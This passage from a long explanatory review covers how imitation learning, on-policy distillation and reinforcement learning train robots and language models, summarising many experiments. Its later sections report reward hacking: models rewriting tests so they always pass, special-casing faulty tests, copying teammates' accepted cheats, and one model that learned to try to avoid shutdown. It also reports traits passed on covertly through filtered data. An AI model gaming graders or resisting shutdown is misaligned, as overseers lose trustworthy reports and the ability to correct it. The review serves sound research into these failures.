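Weighting can cause a similar problem. Yang and colleagues tested DemoDICE, an earlier method that favours recorded behaviour resembling the expert's. DemoDICE reached 82.0% on the lid task, compared with 54.8% for plain cloning. But it reached only 3.6%, compared with 34.4% for cloning, on a task where the robot could push two blocks into two target zones in any order. Yang and colleagues suggest that favouring expert-like behaviour can be fragile when a task has several good solutions.

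Some of their other results suggest that purely expert data can lack variety too. They built training sets from sequences with a given number of consecutive actions that counted as good under the rules. When they required ten such actions in a row, about one action in seven came from outside the expert demonstrations. Yet plain cloning on these sets succeeded 94.7% of the time on a sweeping task and 84.7% on the lid task, compared with 76.0% and 54.8% for cloning the expert demonstrations in the main experiment. The good parts of imperfect attempts may have included situations the experts never encountered, although the amount of data may also have differed.

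*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* recommends filtering with Demo-SCORE only in the final stage of training, when the goal is to do one task reliably. Filtering may narrow the range of situations a policy can handle, so the paper advises against it in pre-training, where broader data may help.

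## Experiments with language models: expert solutions versus the model's own attempts

Each attempt by a real robot takes time and hardware, but a language model can write thousands of solutions in parallel. A computer can check these solutions if the problems are in maths or programming. Researchers can therefore train one copy of a model on an expert's solutions and another on the model's own attempts, then give both the same test.

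### Copying more solutions or scoring the student's own

Thinking Machines Lab compared ways to raise a student model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, from 60% to 70%. The student, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B-Base, had reached 60% through supervised fine-tuning on answers that QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote to 400,000 prompts.

The student's score had been rising by a steady amount with each doubling of the data. On that trend, continued copying would have brought it to 70% at about 2 million prompts, though the lab did not run this training and the figure is an extrapolation. The lab ran on-policy distillation from the same starting point, and the student reached 70% after about 150 training steps, with about 77,000 prompts and four attempts at each.

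| Route from 60% to 70% | Student's operations | Teacher's operations | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying more solutions | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ | Extrapolated |
| On-policy distillation | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | Measured |

If the teacher's solutions already exist, copying them requires compute only for training the student, and on-policy distillation uses about one-ninth as much compute as copying. If the solutions must be generated first, it uses about one-thirtieth as much. The lab also estimates that on-policy distillation takes one-eighteenth of the GPU time when the solutions exist, because a teacher can score many attempts in parallel.

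All these ratios depend on the extrapolated 2 million prompts. They also leave out the first 400,000 solutions, which both routes need. Including them reduces the 9-fold saving to about 3.4-fold and the 30-fold saving to about 4.4-fold. The lab also reports that reinforcement learning reaches 68% with about as much compute as the extra solutions require, but this comparison relies on a run by the developers of Qwen3 and some assumptions about hardware.

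In one example, a student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the phrases that began this line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed from the earlier steps. An outcome filter would have discarded the whole attempt without locating the mistake.

In another experiment, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning and used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final score, while on-policy distillation took fewer than 10. A student trained on 5,120 attempts at a single maths problem still roughly matched its teacher on AIME. According to the lab, reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, which a student can learn quickly once another model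 has found it. Ordinary cloning might have worked just as well, but the lab did not include it in the comparison. Zhang, Gai and colleagues found that on-policy distillation had no advantage over cloning with this kind of teacher.

### Correct solutions that don't suit the student

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. An outcome filter had already removed the wrong solutions. In one comparison, the solutions were either long ones from QwQ-32B-Preview, which tries ideas, doubts them and starts again, or short ones from a model of the same size that goes more directly to the answer. In another, they came from a teacher with either 72 billion or 3 billion parameters. Average scores on five maths tests for some of the students, all from the Qwen2.5 family, were:

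| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

All five students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, and all five larger ones learned more from long solutions. The teacher's size mattered less. Only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher, by at most 3.5 points.

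Size may not be the whole explanation. A 1.5-billion-parameter student that specialised in maths had less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size, so Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack background knowledge. The two largest students also received a kind of fine-tuning that changes fewer parameters.

Small students still benefited from some long solutions. When trained on one long solution for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9, higher than when trained on either kind alone. Filtering out all the long solutions because they were difficult for the student would have lost this benefit.

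A teacher's test score is also a poor guide to how much its students will learn. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) paired 11 teachers with 5 students, using 5,000 maths problems and three training runs per pair. A teacher with 235 billion parameters scored 91.2% on the tests, and one with 8 billion scored 82.5%, but a 7-billion-parameter student reached 52.0% with the smaller teacher's solutions and only 45.0% with the larger one's. No simple rule about size explained the results, since for a student from the Llama family, the largest teacher, DeepSeek-R1, was almost exactly as good as the best.

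Yang and colleagues then looked for a measure that would predict which solutions suit a student. They settled on the *rank-surprisal ratio*:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k r_k}{\sum_k -\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k})}.$$

$r_k$ is the rank of the solution's token $y_k$ in the student's list of likely next tokens, and the denominator is the usual cloning loss. Lower values are better. If every token in a solution were the student's first choice, with a probability of 0.9, the ratio would be about 9.5, and the solution would teach the student little. If every token were the second choice, with a probability of 0.05, the ratio would be about 0.67. If every token were in 500th place, with a probability of 0.0001, it would be about 54. The ratio is therefore low for solutions that the student would seldom write but whose tokens it already ranks highly. The measure's average rank correlation with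 the students' scores after training was 0.86.

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) proposes a different rule, favouring the examples on which teacher and student differ most. Both rules are based on the assumption that the most familiar solutions teach little. But GPT-OSS-20B was one of the teachers whose solutions were least familiar to the 7-billion-parameter student, and they raised the student's score to only 42.7%. This is evidence against simply choosing the most unfamiliar solutions.

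### Letting the expert finish the student's work

A student's early mistakes matter more when a task has many steps. A coding agent may take up to 80 turns to fix a bug, and in each turn it might read a file, run a test or edit the code.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, adapted DAgger to language-model agents that work over many turns. The student starts the task and works alone until a randomly chosen turn, no later than the 30th. The expert then takes over and finishes the task, with no indication that another model wrote the earlier turns. If the code fails any of the task's tests, the team discards the run.

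Training *masks* the student's own turns, giving them a weight of 0 in the loss. The turns stay in the student's context, so it learns how the expert would continue from a situation the student created. In one run, the student searched for the bug for 29 turns without finding it before the expert took over, found it and fixed it. The run passed the tests, so an outcome filter would keep all of it. Without masking, the student would learn to repeat its failed search.

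The larger student had 32 billion parameters, and its expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After training on 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs, the student scored 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. This was 4.6 percentage points (13% in relative terms) higher than the score after training on 2,000 full expert runs. The relative gain was 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student that learned from a less capable expert.

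With more full expert runs in the mixture, the larger student reached 40.0%. Lauffer and colleagues then left out one part of the method at a time:

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter student | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% |
| Full method | 40.0% |
| Without masking | 31.8% |
| Without the filter for repetition | 36.4% |

The repetition filter drops a run if the agent takes exactly the same action three times in a row or reads files at least 20 times in a row. Only 3.6% of the larger student's runs failed this check, and all of them had fixed the bug, yet keeping them lowered its score by 3.6 percentage points. For the smaller student, tested on a different set of bugs, keeping repetitive runs reduced the score from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it had before training. Masking made no difference to the smaller student.

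Training on the student's own successful runs barely helped the smaller student and made the larger one much worse. The theoretical result that filtering one's own attempts can't hurt assumes unlimited data and a student that fits the data perfectly, but this experiment used a fixed batch of runs on a few thousand tasks. A long successful run can also contain many bad turns, all of which the outcome filter keeps.

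Lauffer and colleagues measured the gains over cloning in their own comparisons. Their model's lead over earlier models is less certain, because the best earlier model of the same size fixed 36.4% of the bugs in their tests but 40.2% according to its developers.

### Mixing expert solutions into reinforcement learning

An expert can also help during reinforcement learning when a student fails every attempt at a problem and has nothing to learn from. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) propose LUFFY, a method in which the student makes seven attempts at each maths problem and a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1 serves as the eighth.

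If all seven attempts fail, the average reward of the group is 0.125. The expert's solution then has an advantage of 0.875, and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.125. If six attempts succeed, the average rises to 0.875, and the expert's advantage falls to 0.125. The student therefore imitates the expert most on the problems it can't yet solve.

The first version of LUFFY also multiplied the update for each expert token by the student's probability of that token, as Dynamic Fine-Tuning does. Training then mostly reinforced expert tokens that the student was already likely to produce, and the student soon stopped exploring. The final version increases the weight on unlikely tokens.

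In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) were more concerned about the damage that expert solutions can do. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had a concise style, on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on maths problems first fell, then rose above its starting level, then fell again as the model overfitted. The model learned to write long answers before it got better at solving problems. After one pass through the data, its average answer had grown from 659 tokens to 9,966, much longer than the expert's average of 6,132, while its score on AMC competition problems had fallen from 43.8% to 42.5%.

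Their method, CHORD, adds the cloning loss to the reinforcement learning loss. One version gradually reduces the share of cloning from 90% to 5%. Another keeps the share at 10% and multiplies the loss on each expert token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's probability of that token. This gives little weight to tokens to which the student already assigns a high probability, and to tokens with a probability so low that learning them might disrupt its other behaviour.

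Leaving aside each method's overall scaling, the weights on expert tokens are:

| Student's probability of the token | Cloning | First version of LUFFY | Final LUFFY | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

LUFFY gives the most weight to tokens with a probability of about 0.1, on the view that unlikely tokens may represent skills the student lacks. CHORD gives the most weight to tokens with a probability of 0.5, where the student is uncertain.

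Yan and colleagues tested LUFFY on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with these average scores on six maths tests and three tests of other subjects:

| Training | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Training a model to imitate expert solutions before reinforcement learning improved its results in maths but worsened them outside maths. LUFFY avoided this decline and needed about 40% less computing time than the two-stage method.

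LUFFY did less well in the CHORD experiments, which used a different student model. It scored 52.8% on AMC, about the same as reinforcement learning alone (52.1%) and below cloning followed by reinforcement learning (58.4%). CHORD with token weights scored 62.5%. The CHORD team trained LUFFY on 20,000 problems instead of the original 45,000, but training on the larger set gave a similar score (50.9%). Each team found its own method best, so the comparison is better evidence for limiting the influence of expert solutions than for any particular formula.

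Expert solutions made little difference on a test of using software tools. Reinforcement learning alone scored 77.1%, and CHORD, which also uses expert solutions, scored 78.5%. Long explanations help with competition maths but are seldom needed to choose the right tool.

### Forgetting and generalisation

Training on someone else's text can also damage unrelated skills. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, the model's score on questions about them rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 45%. When chat data replaced 30% of the documents, the instruction-following score fell only to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher, then raised that score to 83% without any loss of the new knowledge.

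In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions or tool use. At the same score on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, measured by KL divergence. An example shows why the two methods can differ. Suppose a network answers with a digit when shown an image of one, and only has to get odd or even right, so any even digit is a correct answer for an image of a 4. It currently answers 8 with a probability of 50%, 4 with 20%, 2 with 10% and an odd digit with 20%.

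Reinforcement learning can remove the odd answers and scale up the rest, to 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. Cloning can instead train the network on labels that always give the answer 2. Both networks are then right every time, but the divergence of the new answers from the old ones is 0.22 with reinforcement learning and 2.3 with cloning.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether learning from failures explains the difference. Reinforcement learning that used only the student's successful attempts preserved old skills about as well as a version that also used failures. Adding another model's wrong answers to supervised fine-tuning as negative examples didn't help. The result depended on whether the student had produced the attempts itself.

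Copying does not have to cause forgetting. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct answers were closest to the network's original ones. A network that cloned those answers forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Cloning the answers of a network trained by reinforcement learning worked as well as reinforcement learning. A filter on expert data could therefore reduce forgetting if it selected answers close to the student's own, which a check on outcomes does not do.

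But it may not be enough for the data to be close to the model's own output when training starts. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers, which should have changed nothing on average, but the model still got worse at following instructions. The lab suggests that each batch differs slightly by chance from the model's true probabilities, so the first updates change the model a little, and it then trains on the output of an older version of itself.

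Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse. The LUFFY results outside maths also support this conclusion. However, Chu and colleagues found that their model needed some supervised fine-tuning first, because without it the model did not follow the required answer format well enough to earn rewards.

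### Demonstrations as hints

A model can learn from an expert's demonstration without being trained to copy its text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the question, an expert's answer and a request to respond in its own way, while the student's prompt contains only the question. The student writes an attempt, and training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's.

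This partly addresses the problem that an expert may have skills the learner lacks, because the teacher has exactly the student's abilities. On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% with the expert's answer in its prompt. With that answer in the prompt, its outputs also stayed closer to its usual ones (a KL divergence of 0.68) than did those of a model trained to imitate the demonstrations (1.26).

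In tests on new facts about natural disasters in 2025, a model trained this way answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that required using the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%.

The difference was larger for a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its training data were medical questions with answers but no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by about 30%. Self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7% and preserved most of the length of its responses.

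Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students on answers that the hinted teacher had written in advance. These students did better than those trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning but worse than those whose own attempts were scored by the teacher. Only part of the benefit therefore came from having good solutions in a familiar style.

### Where on-policy distillation fails

Self-distillation depends on the model's ability to use a hint. On science questions, it beat supervised fine-tuning by 7 percentage points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by 4 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. It also took about four times as long to run.

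Even models that were large enough had other problems. Some students began their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", which they had copied from a teacher whose prompt contained a text, although their own prompts had none. Ignoring the first few tokens in training mostly solved this, but students could pick up less visible habits in the same way. A teacher that knows the answer may also choose a step that the student couldn't have found without it, much as the courier chose a bridge after hearing the radio. Shenfeld and colleagues checked 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them, but valid reasoning can still start from an idea that the teacher got only from the hint.

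Self-distillation also worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step, because a teacher can score only what the student writes, and this student rarely wrote any reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab trained its students on a teacher's solutions before on-policy distillation, because copying can introduce tokens that the students would otherwise never produce. In the experiments by Sriraman and colleagues, standard on-policy distillation failed when the teachers were noisy. These cases show that good feedback on the student's own attempts doesn't always make up for poor attempts or a poor teacher.

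### Learning from what happens next

Some tasks offer no reliable score. For instance, a website may not show whether an agent has filled in a form correctly. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes a way for agents to learn from their own actions without rewards. The agent starts from situations in expert demonstrations, tries its own actions and records what happens.

The agent can train on these records to predict the result of each action, which gives it an implicit world model before it learns to choose actions. It can also compare the results of its own actions with the result of the expert's action, write down why the expert's choice was better, and train on that explanation. Earlier attempts at self-reflection often failed when a model had no outside evidence of its mistakes, but here the environment's response can provide some.

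A model can learn to predict consequences without good examples, as with Dreamer 4's world model. The explanations are more vulnerable to bad examples because they are based on the assumption that the expert's action was the better choice. A model can write a convincing reason to copy the expert's action even if that action works only because of what the expert would do next.

### Data that the current policy did not produce

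Data are hard to keep on-policy in large training systems. Some computers generate attempts while others update the model, so the model trains on attempts that an older version of it produced. Developers usually try to correct for this with importance weights.

In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) instead designed OAPL, an algorithm that works directly with old attempts. It still worked when the attempts came from a version of the model more than 400 updates behind the one being trained. On competition maths, it beat a standard reinforcement learning method with importance weights. It also matched a published coding model while generating a third as many attempts in training. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) argues that language models can learn to reason by offline reinforcement learning, even when all the attempts are collected before training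 begins.

These results show that data don't have to come from the latest policy. But an old version of a student has much the same abilities and habits as the current one, so its attempts suit the student far better than a stronger expert's would.

*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) tested the harder case, in which a student model learns from the attempts of a different model, the teacher. Developers usually throw away the huge number of attempts a teacher makes during its own reinforcement learning. Training students to imitate the successful ones gave worse results than the standard method, in which the finished teacher writes new solutions for them to learn from. Some of the saved successes came from early in the teacher's training, before it had learned its best methods.

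A second approach trained students to prefer the teacher's right answers to its wrong ones. It helped strong students but made weaker ones collapse. Tiwari and colleagues got better results by combining the two approaches. They first trained students to imitate the teacher's solutions to problems it always solved, then trained them on pairs of right and wrong answers to problems it sometimes failed, from easy to hard. For each problem, they chose the answers to which the teacher assigned the highest probability, because these also tended to be likely for the students.

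On average, this matched the standard method without any new solutions from the teacher. All the attempts still came from another model. The same records had previously produced poor students, but they became useful once they were selected by difficulty and likelihood as well as success.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that if reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing successes more frequent, it can't replace an expert who knows something new. They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Models trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than their base models when $k$ was 1, but lower when $k$ was large.

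For example, suppose a base model solves a hard problem 1% of the time. With 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of at least one success. Reinforcement learning might raise the model's success rate on most other problems to 90% but eliminate the rare approach that solves this one. The trained model would be much better in ordinary use but solve fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each.

Later work suggests that this narrowing is not inevitable. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt. Ritter and colleagues report that OAPL improved pass@k, so the choice of algorithm may matter too. In the self-distillation experiments, the students kept their advantage over the base model up to 128 attempts, but they had expert demonstrations to learn from.

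A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in principle it could produce any solution. In practice, how much it can learn from its own attempts is limited by how often they earn a reward. AlphaGo Zero had a winner to learn from in every game, but a model given only very hard maths problems may never solve one.

Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems with reinforcement learning. The reward rose on an easy set of problems but fell to zero on a hard set. When they included one of DeepSeek-R1's solutions in each group of the model's attempts, the reward rose on the hard set too.

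## Experiments with language models: bad behaviour learned from examples that passed the filter

An outcome filter for a language model usually checks one thing, such as whether the final number is right or whether the code passes its tests. A student model trained on the examples that pass also learns everything else in them. An example can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, pass because its author tampered with the test, or carry a trait of its author that nobody could detect by reading the example.

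### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Many methods for training a model on its own solutions follow the loop in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022):

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question, after seeing a few worked examples.
2. If the answer is wrong, the model gets the right answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
3. A fresh copy of the original model trains on all the reasoning that ended in the right answer, without the hints.
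4. The trained copy starts the next round.

The loop is based on the assumption that reasoning that leads to right answers is better than reasoning that doesn't. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% after training this way, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly. But lucky guesses also pass the check on a multiple-choice test. Passing is even weaker evidence of good reasoning after a hint, because the hint gives the model the answer its reasoning has to reach.

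Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, measured how solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning affect a model over several rounds of training. In each round, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K and then trained on those that passed a filter. A filter that checks only the answer keeps a solution that says 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the right answer, 45. The strictest filter also checked the steps, using a program that recalculated the arithmetic it could find, looked for quantities that changed without explanation, and rejected impossible results such as a negative number of people.

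The model started at 80.5% on the test problems:

| Solutions kept for training | Number in round 1 | After round 2 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per problem, at random | 7,473 | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Those with the model's most common answer | 47,561 | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| Those with the right answer | 46,836 | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Those with the right answer that passed the step checks | 30,983 | 86.7% | 91.0% |

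About 34% of the solutions with right answers failed the step checks. Accuracy stopped improving after two or three rounds when those solutions were kept in the data, but continued to rise when they were removed. The model trained on checked steps also improved more on MATH-500, which was not part of its training. Its accuracy there rose from 45.5% to 51.2%, compared with 46.2% for the model trained with the answer check.

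The step checks were crude. They allowed one wrong sum in five, passed any solution whose sums the program could not read, and may have rejected some sound solutions for clumsy wording. In the first round, the random selection had only a sixth as much data as the answer check, so wrong answers may not be the only reason for its decline. The comparison between the answer check and the step check is more convincing, because the step check did better with a third fewer examples.

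Estimates of how often flawed reasoning leads to right answers depend on the questions and the judge. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) puts the rate at 50% to 69% for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the flaws in competition maths into six kinds. Some are harmless, such as finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value. Others would fail on other problems, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

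Mang and colleagues use the term "miracle step" for a correct expression that suddenly appears after confused working. Memory is a likely cause. When the team made the model answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws.

More capable models also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The team tested them on 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's was flawed in 12 of its 25.

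Such flaws also complicate the pass@k comparisons that researchers use to judge whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, a model trained on outcomes alone got the right answer to about 58% of the problems, but only 26.7% by sound reasoning. When Mang and colleagues instead rewarded reasoning that met a marking scheme for each problem, the share solved by sound reasoning rose to 62.6%, and miracle steps became 71% less common.

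Flawed reasoning does not always lower accuracy, because a model may not use the reasoning it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding the answer but not the reasoning. They cut the reasoning short at different points and measured how much this changed the model's answer. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning mattered less after training than before. On the tasks where it mattered least, a model trained to answer without reasoning first did about as well. Filtering on the reasoning in such tasks means judging text that has little to do with how the model gets its answers. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning on good reasoning before reinforcement learning made the reasoning matter more.

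### Passing by exploiting the grader

A model can also pass a check without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, fine-tuned models on about a thousand answers that gamed the scoring of small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then gamed other kinds of scoring too. One of them, GPT-4.1, also picked up unrelated bad behaviour, such as trying to avoid being shut down.

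That dataset consisted largely of deliberate hacks. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that about one hack in a hundred examples can be enough for a model to learn to cheat. They turned the Countdown number game into a coding task with two files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model can solve the task honestly by writing an expression that reaches the target, or cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes or by changing the target to an easier number.

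The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 solutions and occasionally cheated when it could not find a real one. An outcome filter removed the few hundred that failed the test, including any honest ones, and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 190 of the solutions it kept, or 1.2%, were cheats.

Without training on these solutions, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six on the filtered solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. These models almost never cheated right after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheated in most of their attempts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96% of the time when it always chose its most probable token. Llama-3.1-8B had the same training and hardly ever cheated.

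So few examples can matter because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the student already tries. If a student cheats in 1% of its attempts, a batch of 256 contains two or three cheats on average, and each gets the full reward. The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where the students wrote code that returned the answers expected by the visible tests.

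Removing every hacked answer may not be enough either. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a solution could pass them all only by including a special case for the wrong one. A prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this took a special case, and the model used one in 28% of its solutions. The team kept only honest solutions, checking them with another model and by hand, which left 146. They then deleted the prompt from these examples and trained GPT-4o-mini on them.

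On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked more than it had before training. When the team left the prompt in the training examples, hacking fell.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest code. The model mentioned the tests in half of the solutions, stated an intention to pass them in about a third, and noted in a fifth that a test was wrong. In one case it considered working around a wrong test before writing the correct function.

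A simplified calculation shows how honest examples can increase hacking. Suppose that a model without the prompt thinks about the tests in 10% of its solutions and hacks in 40% of those, so it hacks in 4% of all solutions. With the prompt, it thinks about the tests in half of its solutions and still hacks in 40% of those. After the filter removes the hacks, 37.5% of the remaining solutions contain such thoughts. A student that learns to think about the tests this often will hack in more than 4% of its solutions, unless training also reduces its chance of acting on the thoughts from 40% to below about 11%.

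If a student already hacks often, it has less to pick up from the thoughts and more to learn from the honest endings. This fits the team's results from training other models on the same examples, where hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates. In every model, deleting the prompt still led to more hacking than keeping it.

The experiment used one small coding dataset and a multiple-choice version of it. Several readers pointed out that training on the code without the reasoning would test the explanation better, and Azarbal agreed. Azarbal and colleagues do not think this effect explains why commercial models hack today.

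### Copying a cheat without training

A language model can also learn a cheat from text in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each a session with one of six commercial models. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, along with instructions not to write special cases for tests and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. In the first experiment, 7% of the agents cheated when working alone.

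Other agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped later agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why rejection reduced copying. Agents can also learn from a cheat, even a rejected one, how to pass a test that every correct solution fails, which would explain why so many still copied rejected cheats.

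Warnings from honest teammates helped more, particularly before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The influence mostly lasted only while the text was in the agent's context. When the same conversation moved on to a second problem, with nothing in the record, 70% of the agents that had been shown an accepted cheat broke the rule again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Training would make such a habit harder to remove, because it changes the model's parameters. If a developer collected the accepted work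 of such a team as training data, the cheats would pass the filter, as they did in *Countdown-Code*. Vaid did not test whether training on this data would cause lasting harm.

### Traits that leave no visible trace

A person who reads a hacked solution carefully can usually spot the hack. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where reading does not help, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with open models. A teacher model is instructed to love cats, then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators. A student model trains on 10,000 of the remaining sequences without seeing the instruction, and may then name cats as its favourite animal far more often than before.

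The effect depends on teacher and student having the same starting point. Suppose that both networks start with parameters $\theta_0$ and that training changes the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the network's outputs on some inputs respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$, and

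$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's training step never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the inputs are. If the student had started from different parameters, matching the same outputs could have moved it in an unrelated direction. Chauhan and Shah (2026) give an extreme example in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, where a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits by matching a teacher's outputs on pure noise, provided that it shared the teacher's initial parameters.

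In the number experiment, the teacher differs from the student only in its instruction. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the teacher's numbers still carry information about that instruction. On average, the sequences are more probable with the instruction than without it, because the average log-ratio of the two probabilities is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. A student with the same parameters starts with the same associations between numbers and instructions, and the small amounts of information in thousands of sequences can add up.

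Liu and colleagues tested three models as both teachers and students. Each teacher had an instruction to prefer owls, and these are the rates at which the students later chose owls:

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
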